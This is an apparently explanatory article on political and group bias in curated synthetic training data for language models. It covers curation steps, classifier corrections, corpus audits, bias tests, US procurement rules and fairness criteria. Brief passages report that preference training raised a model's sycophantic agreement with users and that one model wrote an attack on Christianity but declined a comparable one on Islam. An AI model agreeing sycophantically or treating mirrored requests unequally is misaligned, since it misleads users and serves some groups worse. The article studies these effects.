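# Reducing political and group bias in curated synthetic training data for language models

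## How synthetic training data is made, curated and skewed

A large language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is, given the text so far, and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers train it on a very large body of text. People used to write nearly all of this text, but much of it is now synthetic data, which is text written by other language models or by earlier versions of the same model. Developers seldom use everything a model generates. They curate it by deciding which examples to keep and how much each one counts in training.

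Developers curate synthetic data mostly for quality, selecting fluent texts with correct answers. But their filtering rules can also favour one political side or one group's speech, intentionally or not. A model trained on the filtered texts then tends to reproduce that bias.

### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computation. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting model has a broad command of language and facts but is a poor assistant.

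Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts with example responses. In the notation of *Select and Improve* (2026), where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, fine-tuning maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Nothing in this sum separates the facts in a response from its slant. Whatever the example responses have in common becomes more probable.

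Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on these pairs to give any response a single score, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning more generally, the model writes its own responses during training, a reward function $R(x,y)$ scores each one, and training raises the expected reward. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can supply the score.

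The textbook account by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows roughly this order, but cautions that recipes differ between models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, follows the recipe of the open model Olmo 3, fine-tuning on 2.1 million examples and then running DPO on 150,000 pairs.

Synthetic text now enters at each of these stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a technical report on six open models, describes a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. For the later stages, the team used two other companies' models to write both the tasks and the demonstrations. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them rephrased web text, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents an entirely synthetic pre-training corpus. Cost is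 one reason to use synthetic data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared preference data from people and from models at equal spending, and found that the synthetic data gave better results on small budgets. As budgets grew, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarization.

### One curation step

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied political bias in news writing. They cut American news articles into blocks of 256 tokens, gave a model one block, and had it write the next 256.

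Suppose a developer wants training data of this kind about immigration. The work starts with a choice of prompts, here the openings of real articles. A generator, the model that writes the candidate texts, then produces $k$ different continuations of each opening; Wang and colleagues set $k = 4$ when they tested remedies for bias. These $k$ texts are the candidate pool for that prompt. A scorer rates every one of them, and the developer keeps the candidate with the highest score,

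$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i \le k} R(x, y_i),$$

and fine-tunes a model on the pairs $(x, y^{*})$.

The scorer can be a fixed rule, a classifier, a reward model, or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade responses against written criteria. NVIDIA, for example, ran a content-safety classifier over fine-tuning responses for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The rule for which responses to keep also varies. *Text-to-Stage* (2026), on turning stories into stage layouts, keeps the candidate that a fixed formula scores highest for each prompt and optionally drops candidates below a minimum score. A minimum score can remove every candidate for a prompt, which removes the prompt too. If the scorer rates continuations of one side's articles a little lower on average, that side loses prompts as well as responses.

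### Preference bias and disparate bias

This literature uses "bias" for two different faults. One is preference bias, a model's inclination toward the outlook or style of one group. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as a stronger tendency toward certain people, things or ideas that may affect a response's neutrality. For example, a model has a preference bias to the right if it receives equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning openings on immigration and continues 65% of them in a right-leaning way.

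Disparate bias is a gap between groups in how well a model performs. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) calls such gaps performance disparities and defines them as systematic variation in accuracy or another measure across demographic groups. For example, a hypothetical model might correctly answer 85% of questions about visa rules when they are asked in standard American English, but only 75% when the same questions are asked in Nigerian English. It would serve one group worse even if its answers favored no position on immigration. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that the preference training then in use created disparities between English dialects.

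The distinction between preference bias and disparate bias matters because a remedy for one may not affect the other. Wang and colleagues saw preference bias rise and disparate bias fall under repeated training on synthetic data. A smaller gap between groups is not always an improvement, since a model that performs equally badly for every group has no gap. The groups in their measure of disparate bias were also easy and hard mathematics problems, so the result is at best indirect evidence about groups of people.

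### Where the skew enters

Skew can come from the mix of prompts, the generator, the scorer, and the shares of the final mixture. The immigration example shows how these effects add up. It uses invented numbers for a developer who wants 1,000 continuations, half of them right-leaning. People disagree about whether half is the right target.

In an example with no skew, the generator receives 500 left-leaning and 500 right-leaning openings, and it keeps the lean of the opening four times out of five. The right-leaning openings produce 400 right-leaning continuations and the left-leaning openings produce another 100. That makes 500 right-leaning continuations in total, as the developer wanted.

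If 600 of the openings used as prompts lean left and 400 lean right, the same generator gives 120 + 320 = 440 right-leaning continuations. Such a split can arise unintentionally from the left-to-right ratio of the archive that supplied the openings, or from which people use a service, if their queries become the prompts. Wang and colleagues deliberately built a three-to-two split into their 5,000 starting articles, then shrank the smaller group's share further each round to imitate users who give up on a model that serves them badly.

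The generator also adds its own slant. Suppose it receives 600 left-leaning openings and 400 right-leaning ones, and it keeps the slant of 90% of the left-leaning openings but only 70% of the right-leaning ones, perhaps because it drifts toward one side's vocabulary ("undocumented" rather than "illegal") or always quotes the same sort of expert. If the rest switch sides, the number of right-leaning texts falls from 400 to 60 + 280 = 340, a change that an audit of the prompts alone would miss.

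The generator's tendencies matter even more for much synthetic pre-training text, because hardly any of it is scored afterward. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic text unverified, filtering out only gross defects such as truncated texts and endless loops. It argued that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that the few bad ones are ordinary noise. That seems reasonable for arithmetic slips, which are not skewed in any particular direction, but it does not carry over to political lean. If a generator makes the same loaded choice of words in a million documents, the choices do not cancel out, and the model trained on them learns the pattern.

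A generator may produce texts so similar that even an excellent scorer has little to choose from. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that repeated sampling from one model often yields little variation. To get more variation for a test of discrimination in job advice, it required the generator to write responses recommending each of the two jobs. A developer could likewise request immigration stories with different political leans.

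Suppose the scorer rates left-leaning continuations slightly higher than right-leaning ones of equal quality. Because the developer keeps only the top candidate, any difference in score, however small, decides the choice between otherwise equal candidates. A right-leaning text then survives only if all four candidates in its pool lean right. The chance of that is $0.7^4$, or about 24%, for a right-leaning opening and $0.1^4$, or 0.01%, for a left-leaning one. Of the 1,000 continuations, 96 now lean right. Real candidates also differ in fluency and accuracy, so a real scorer with this fault would leave between 96 and 340 right-leaning continuations, but a small flaw still skews the data more at this step than at any other in the example.

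*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) lists several ways such flaws enter preference data, including unrepresentative samples of people and prejudiced annotators, and adds that judge models show biases resembling human ones. Automated filters for pre-training data are cruder, and Van Duijn and colleagues warn that they can suppress legitimate text in African American English. That skew is against a group of speakers rather than a political view, and it could plausibly lead to disparate bias.

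Some preference pairs are labelled by assuming that one model writes better than another. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a large model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected response in 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 showed more than double its earlier rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user. Training on these pairs alone also left the rate higher than training only on pairs that another model had judged. Political lean can't be inferred from sycophancy, but the result suggests that removing political topics from the prompts would be a weak safeguard, since a trait can pass through data that looks neutral.

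Finally, the developer mixes the curated texts with the other training data. If the developer adds 1,000 human-written articles, evenly split, to the 1,000 continuations, right-leaning texts make up (96 + 500) / 2,000, or about 30% of the mix. If the model then sees each synthetic text three times and each human one once, the right-leaning share of what it sees drops to (288 + 500) / 4,000, just under 20%, even though the texts are the same.

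Developers usually set these shares for reasons unrelated to politics. The K2 Team compared three mixtures in which web text made up 36.8%, 24.5% or 23.0% of the tokens, and chose the first because it had the best predicted average on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and reasoning. At the largest size in the comparison, the predicted gap between the best and worst mixtures was about two points. Moving the web share by nearly 14 percentage points may well have changed the political make-up of the corpus, but the comparison cannot show in which direction because none of the benchmarks measures political lean.

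### Two levers

A developer who finds only 96 right-leaning texts in 1,000 can do two different things about it.

One way to reduce the bias is to change which response is kept. The generator wrote 4,000 candidates, and the scorer discarded most of the right-leaning ones. About 99% of the pools for right-leaning openings contain at least one right-leaning candidate, as do about 34% of the pools for left-leaning openings. A different scorer could therefore have kept up to 603 right-leaning texts from the same candidates, and 500 is possible. About 100 of those 500 would have to continue a left-leaning opening, so the model would also learn to switch from left to right partway through an article. Where all four candidates in a pool lean left, selection cannot help, and the developer has to generate more candidates or change the prompt.

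The other lever is reweighting, which leaves the chosen texts alone and changes how much each one counts. In fine-tuning, this means putting a weight $w_i$ on each example's loss $\ell_i$ (the penalty for giving that example a low probability):

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If each of the 904 left-leaning texts has a weight of 1, each of the 96 right-leaning texts needs a weight of 904 / 96, or about 9.4, for the two sides to count equally. Sampling the right-leaning texts 9.4 times as often has the same effect on average. Both methods work without new text, but they add no variety, so half the training signal comes from the same 96 texts, with their particular errors and turns of phrase.

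The two methods can be combined, as in the remedy Wang and colleagues propose, which scores candidates by rule and also draws more texts from the group whose share has been shrinking. Either method requires a person or a classifier to label every text or every prompt, for example by marking which of the thousand articles lean right.

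## Choosing a political target and measuring lean

In the immigration example, the developer wanted 500 of the 1,000 continuations to lean right. Another developer might want 400, or might not care about the count as long as the finished model helps supporters and opponents of immigration equally well. These targets call for different measurements, since counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents is of little use to a developer who wants the model to help both sides equally.

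### Four candidate targets

Equal shares of left-leaning and right-leaning text are the easiest target to state and check, because the developer can count texts without judging who is right about immigration. Choosing what to count is difficult, because left and right mean different things in different countries, a two-way count leaves out centrist text, and someone has to decide how far each side extends.

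Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in all six training corpora they examined, but they do not argue for correcting this with an equal balance. They think real neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defences of Nazism and could violate constitutions or human rights. Instead, they ask developers to document the data so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour back to it. Their argument is good against equal shares for every opinion but weaker against equal shares for the mainstream left and right of one country, since a developer can leave Nazism out of both halves. The developer would still have to decide where the mainstream ends, which people also disagree about.

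Balanced training data may not produce a balanced model. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Their classifier labelled 46.8% of the articles GPT-2 generated as right-leaning before this training and 53.7% after it. A developer therefore needs to know whether the target applies to the data or to the model.

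One target is for the model to treat mirrored requests equally. If one user asks for an essay in favour of gun control and another asks for one in favour of gun rights, both should get the same effort and tone. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this target in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They see bias as inconsistency rather than having opinions, so in their view a person who dislikes all animals equally is not biased against cats. This definition lets the developer look for bias without first deciding which side is correct.

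The main objection to mirrored requests is that the paired subjects may not be equivalent. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism. Obama and Reagan did different things, so honest criticisms of them could differ in severity and in the caveats they need. A scorer that looks for symmetry could count that difference as bias. Whoever chooses the pairs also decides which subjects count as equivalent.

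A developer could instead aim to match the population's views. If 40% of adults want less immigration, about 40% of the texts that take a position would argue for less. This target is based on opinion polls rather than the developer's taste. As a variant, Phan and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer the policies of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate before making recommendations, because the midpoint between left and right on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. One objection to matching public opinion is that a model with users in a hundred countries has no single public to match. Opinion also changes after training ends, majorities can be wrong about facts, and a view with 3% support would almost vanish from the data.

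Putting accuracy first means accepting whatever lean results. On a question with a known answer, it's hard to defend making a model less accurate so that its answers look balanced. This target can conflict with the others. Phan and colleagues cite work by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training for truthfulness itself made models lean further left. As Phan and colleagues report it, the finding could mean that the facts favour the left on the questions tested or that the truthfulness data was itself slanted.

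Accuracy also leaves many political questions open. Whether a country should admit more immigrants, for example, depends partly on values. Even a text whose sentences are all true can have a slant. Reporting that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims leaves a different impression from reporting that it contained controversial claims but was well received.

A developer can use more than one of these targets. Accuracy could govern factual claims, equal treatment could govern requests for persuasive writing, and a stated share could govern open-ended text such as news continuations. This division seems sensible, but part of the dispute then becomes which questions count as factual and which as contested.

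### US federal purchasing rules

The US government has set a kind of political target through its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that covers language models bought by federal agencies. These models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the only example of ideological dogma in the order's neutrality principle, DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The example comes from the left, but the principle's wording would also cover dogma from the right.

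Agencies apply the order through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget that restates the principle without the DEI example. It sets no required ratio of left to right and no passing score. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, details of training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo's example of such an evaluation is testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The rules therefore come closest to putting accuracy first, with equal treatment of mirrored requests as an optional check.

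It's less clear how they apply to curated data. A scorer that accidentally favours left-leaning texts, like the one in the immigration example, would not obviously break the ban on intentional judgments, though the resulting model might not be neutral. If a developer deliberately adds right-leaning texts until the sides are equal, the memo leaves unclear whether the developer has inserted a political judgment or removed one.

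The memo is in force as of early December 2026 and will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Energy Department gave its buyers separate instructions in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The Pentagon's 20 October guidance, which Harper describes, supplies contract templates and makes compliance mandatory.

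The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts on behalf of other agencies, has chosen softer wording. Large technology companies objected to its draft contract clause, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly omits that phrase and no longer bans embedded partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" toward factual and objective answers, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the outputs. The government may test a model for bias and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow (the law firm Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final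 Language of AI Contract Clause*).

These rules bind only companies that sell to the government. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, may go further. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

Hickok (2026) criticises the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first complaint matters more here because a vendor who chooses the prompts, the judge and the scoring scale has a lot of control over the result.

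### Correcting a classifier's count

Developers cannot read a million documents, so they usually measure lean with a classifier. Wang and colleagues, whose news-writing experiments supplied the immigration example, have a model continue 1,000 articles, half from left-leaning and half from right-leaning outlets. A classifier labels each continuation left or right, and the model's score is the share labeled right. They treat 0.5 as neutral.

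The classifier makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the fraction of truly right-leaning texts that it labels right, and its specificity is the fraction of the other texts that it correctly does not. If $p$ is the true right-leaning share, the observed share is

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\cdot p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p).$$

The first term counts the right-leaning texts that the classifier caught, and the second counts the left-leaning texts that it mislabelled. Solving for $p$ gives

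$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Wang and colleagues report an observed share of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, after fine-tuning on real articles and before any training on synthetic ones. Their classifier has an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the fraction of the texts labelled right that really lean right) with sensitivity. If the classifier errs equally often in both directions, sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.94, and the true share is (0.559 + 0.94 − 1) / 0.88, or 56.7%, only 0.8 percentage points above the observed share.

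But Wang and colleagues measured that F1 on the openings of human-written articles, not on model-generated text. If sensitivity on generated text is 0.90 and specificity is 0.80, the observed 55.9% implies a true share of (0.559 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 51%, and the model is practically neutral. If the two values are swapped, the true share is about 66%. A developer should have people label a few hundred of the generated texts and use the error rates measured on them.

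The labels are another weak point because they come from the outlet. A left-leaning newspaper's report on a storm counts as left-leaning, and a classifier can score well by recognising a newspaper's style. *Bias Amplification* removed identifying information about outlets and authors for its earlier three-way classifier, which has a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) of 0.92. It also warns that a classifier trained on news from 2012 to 2018 may need recalibration for later text. The neutral point needs checking too. It is a third in a three-way scheme with equal groups, while a two-way scheme has to label every centrist continuation left or right. Running the classifier on the real continuations of the same 1,000 articles would show whether it returns 50% on balanced human writing. If it returns 54%, for example, that is a better baseline than 50%.

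Classifier errors distort the set of flagged documents far more when political text is rare, as it is in a general training corpus. For example, if 5% of 10,000 documents are political, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for political content would find 450 of the 500 political documents. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475 documents, so only 450 of the 925 flagged documents, or about 49%, would be political.

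The correction formula still recovers the overall share, (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 5%, but it can't identify which documents were flagged by mistake. A developer who deletes every flagged document loses 475 nonpolitical documents along with the 450 political ones.

False alarms also distort the estimate of lean. Suppose the political documents lean left by three to one, and the classifier's 475 false alarms are split evenly between left and right. The classifier then counts about 575 left and 350 right documents, so a true ratio of 3 appears as 1.6. If most of the false alarms fall on one side, they can instead create a skew that isn't there. Raising the specificity to 99.5% cuts the false alarms to about 48 and raises precision to 90%. When political text is this rare, a developer therefore gains much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few political documents.

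### An audit of real training corpora

Ceron and colleagues audited the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because their corpora are public and hardly overlap. They randomly sampled the larger corpora, used all of the preference data, and excluded non-English text and the code and mathematics subsets. Two mid-sized language models then labelled each document left, right or neutral, and one model's label took precedence when the two labels contradicted each other.

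| Corpus | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pre-training | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of pre-training | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
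| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 (5.75–6.90) |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 (4.17–4.80) |

On average, 5.4% of the pre-training documents had a political lean, compared with about 2.5% in the two later mixes, but the split between left and right was much more lopsided in the later mixes. The older Olmo 2 shows the same pattern. Its fine-tuning sample had 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones, or nearly 12 to 1.

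The intervals in the table allow for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes, which can distort estimates of rare categories. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on news articles that people had labelled individually. It caught 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, which is why they think they may have undercounted the left. False alarms are harder to assess. The published precision figures imply that about 8% of the articles that did not lean left were labelled left anyway. Using that rate in the correction formula for Dolma 3 gives a left-leaning share of about minus 8%, which is impossible, so the false alarm rate must be lower on general web text than on news. This is plausible because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a report on Congress.

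How much lower is unknown. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on documents from Dolma, but the test set had no neutral documents, so the false alarm rate can't be estimated from it. The classifier labeled 3.84% of the corpus as left-leaning, and even a 1% false alarm rate would account for about a quarter of those documents.

A second check does not rely on the classifier to judge lean. Ceron and colleagues used web addresses to identify documents from 94 well-known news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb and right-leaning ones 0.22%; for Dolma 3 the figures were 1.09% and 0.20%. This supports the direction of the skew but is weaker evidence of its size, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list counted as left-leaning. The audit makes a good case that these corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text by American standards, though its exact ratios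 are less certain.

The audit does not show whether people or models wrote the skewed text in the two later mixes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes 125,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs in which models wrote both responses. If those pairs all belong to the preference mix of about 255,000 documents, and each document is one pair, models wrote at least roughly half of that mix. The audit has no comparable figure for the fine-tuning mix, which has the highest ratio, so the 6.29 can't count as a measurement of skew in synthetic data or of how curation affected it.

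Two of the most common topics in the political part of the fine-tuning mix have keywords that include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect". These topics seem to contain replies that discourage prejudice, which developers often add for safety. If the classifier labels many such replies as left-leaning, some of the skew is a by-product of safety training. Whether that part of the skew counts as political bias depends on the chosen target.

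Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and the environment. If $s$ documents support a policy and $o$ oppose it, the stance of the corpus is

$$S = \frac{s-o}{s+o},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. In The Pile, 971 documents support a larger welfare state and 447 oppose it, so the stance is 524 / 1,418, or 0.37. On restricting migration the stance is only −0.07, with 459 documents in favour and 533 against. In Olmo 2's fine-tuning mix it is −0.67, though that figure rests on just 104 documents. All of the corpora point the same way on every issue, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix has a significantly stronger stance than the pooled pre-training data on five of the eight.

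They then compared these stances with the models' answers to policy questions. The correlation across the eight issues averaged 0.88 over seven model-corpus pairs. It ranged from 0.96 for the fine-tuned Olmo 3 and its fine-tuning mix to 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile. The last figure is not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

With only eight issues, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2, whose correlation is also 0.88, runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve Olmo 3, so the average mostly describes one family of models. Averaging within each family first gives about 0.82.

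A high correlation shows that a model leans most strongly on the issues where its training data does, but not that the two lean equally far. If the model were 0.3 further left than its data on every issue, the correlation would still be 1.

It also cannot link a model to its own corpus, because the pre-training corpora are so similar. The stances of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's, so their correlation with The Pile's must be at least 0.84, although Falcon 2 never trained on The Pile. Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association and does not establish that changing the data would change the model proportionally. Testing that requires training models on deliberately altered data.

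### Questionnaires

The policy answers in the audit came from a questionnaire, the oldest way to measure a model's politics. The tester presents statements such as "childcare should be free" and records whether the model agrees. Phan and colleagues recount that Rozado gave standard political orientation tests to ChatGPT and later to 24 models, and found consistently left-of-centre answers. The tests take few resources to run and let researchers compare models with people who took the same test.

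The usual objection to such tests is that responses are highly sensitive to paraphrase, as Röttger and colleagues found in work cited by Phan and colleagues. A model may agree with both a statement and its opposite, in which case the test has measured a tendency to agree.

Ceron and colleagues address this by testing each statement many times. They take 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. They write each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal of meaning, and pair each version with 12 different instructions. This gives 72 wordings, and with 30 samples of each, the model answers every statement 2,160 times. They average the answers to get the model's stance on a policy, flipping the sign for statements that oppose it.

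This largely removes the effect of any single wording, but it makes scores near zero ambiguous. A model that always gives a middling answer and one that agrees and disagrees equally often both score about 0. The spread of answers across the 72 wordings would distinguish them, so a developer should report it next to the average. The audit also mixes countries, since the statements come from European politics while the instructions for labelling the documents define left and right by reference to Democrats and Republicans.

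Phan and colleagues use a different format, taken from Mazeika and colleagues. The model chooses between US policy proposals, and its choices place it on a scale alongside American politicians. This comparison makes the score easier to interpret, but only for US politics.

Neither format shows much about how the model behaves when nobody asks for its opinion. Many more users ask a model to explain a policy or draft a speech than ask whether it agrees with a statement about childcare. A model that declines to take sides on a questionnaire can still write better drafts for one side than for the other.

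### Paired prompts and single responses

Paired-prompt tests look for that difference directly. Anthropic's 2025 even-handedness test pairs requests from opposite sides of a political dispute and checks whether the model treats them comparably. The model should help with both when the requests are acceptable and decline both when they are not.

Phan and colleagues built a test with 50 pairs of subjects and asked the model for both positive and negative writing about each. A judge model produces two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it compares the two responses in a pair against a list of 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as selective omission, and records no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each response separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues average each score over the whole test and report it as a percentage.

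They use two scores because a model can do well on either one and still give bad answers. A model that fills every answer with caveats treats both sides alike but helps nobody. If a model instead writes whatever propaganda users request, it is helpful to everyone, but each answer may be manipulative.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
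| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B (small open model) | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |

Phan and colleagues ran all three tests in the table. GPT-5.5 looks nearly perfect on even-handedness but poor on Sentiment Consistency. Both results can hold because a model can write both requested essays and still put more warnings in one of them. A single figure for a model's political balance can therefore be very different depending on which test is chosen.

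Absolute Sentiment Consistency scores depend on how strict the judge is. If the three grades count as 100%, 50% and 0%, GPT-5.5's average pair falls somewhat below "slight bias", and a more lenient judge would put it higher. Phan and colleagues found that other frontier judges ranked the models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. GPT-5.5 was also the judge in these results, so it graded its own answers.

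Helpfulness Consistency averages the ratings of individual responses, so despite its name it measures how helpful the model is overall, not whether it helps both sides equally. GPT-5.5's score of 76.3% could mean 76.3% for both sides, or 90% for one and 62.6% for the other. A developer who wants equal treatment should report the average for each side and the gap between them.

The two scores can also trade off against each other. Phan and colleagues gave Claude models the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's published system prompt. Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell at about the same rate, so the combined score barely changed. Training on paired prompts is meant to raise both.

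OpenAI's 2025 evaluation grades each response on its own for five techniques of bias, according to Phan and colleagues. This works for questions with no natural mirror image, which probably includes most political questions users ask, but it can miss differences that only a comparison reveals. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique with many qualifications. Asked the same about Christianity, it wrote a ten-point indictment. A grader who saw only one of these answers might find it defensible.

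### Human ratings

Ordinary readers can also rate how slanted a response seems. This is the most direct measure for a developer worried about users' trust, because it captures what users perceive. Readers' own politics affect what they regard as neutral, so an average rating of "no slant" can mean that everyone found the answer fair, or that Democrats thought it leaned right and Republicans thought it leaned left. The developer should recruit raters from both parties, hide which model wrote the text, and report the results by party.

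The automated measures also depend on human ratings. *Bias Amplification* takes its outlet labels from AllSides, which combines the assessments of experts from both parties with those of the general public. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles that two annotators with postgraduate degrees had rated on a seven-point scale, with an undergraduate settling their disagreements. The annotators were asked to consider which issues an article covered as well as its language and political alignment, so an even-handed article about a subject that mostly interests one party could count as leaning towards that party.

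Agreement between human annotators limits what any classifier can achieve. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators judge the stance of 200 documents. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on cuts to public spending. A developer balancing texts about government budgets should expect even careful readers to disagree about which side many of the texts take.

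## Choosing a fairness criterion and measuring group bias

Groups are easier to count than political leanings, because readers who disagree about which side a budget article takes will usually agree on whether a biography describes a man or a woman. But the developer still has to decide what should be equal between the groups, and some kinds of equality rule out others.

### What should be equal

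Suppose a developer has biographies of nurses and physicians, and a model that labels each biography with a profession. Let $g$ be the person's group, $t$ a trait such as profession, $y$ the correct label and $\hat{y}$ the model's label.

Equal representation concerns only how much of the data describes each group. If $n_g$ of the $N$ texts describe group $g$, and the developer wants that share to be $q_g$, the criterion is $n_g / N = q_g$. For example, $q_g$ might be one half or the group's share of the population.

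Independence of trait and group requires each trait to be equally common in every group:

$$P(t \mid g = \text{women}) = P(t \mid g = \text{men}).$$

Equal opportunity applies to the model's labels. Among people who really belong to profession $c$, the model should recognise the same fraction of each group:

$$P(\hat{y} = c \mid y = c,\ \text{women}) = P(\hat{y} = c \mid y = c,\ \text{men}).$$

Equal accuracy compares the fraction of correct labels across groups, $P(\hat{y} = y \mid g)$, for all professions combined. A swap criterion requires $f(x) = f(x')$, where $f$ is the model's output and $x'$ is $x$ with only a name or pronoun changed.

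These invented counts show how the criteria can conflict:

| Group | True profession | Biographies | Labelled nurse | Labelled physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Nurse | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Women | Physician | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Men | Nurse | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Men | Physician | 80 | 24 | 56 |

Half of the biographies describe women, so the data meets a target of equal representation, but it fails independence because 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The model recognises 90% of nurses and 70% of physicians in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. It labels 86% of the women correctly but only 74% of the men, because more of the men are physicians. Raising the figure for men to 86% without changing anything else would break equal opportunity, because the model would have to recognise 68 of the 80 male physicians, or 85%, but still only 70% of the female ones.

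A better model could remove this conflict. If it recognised 90% of both professions, it would be 90% accurate for both groups. But even a perfect model would label 80% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses, so equal opportunity and independence remain in conflict as long as the groups differ in profession. The swap criterion doesn't settle the choice between them either, since a model that ignores names and pronouns could still produce this table.

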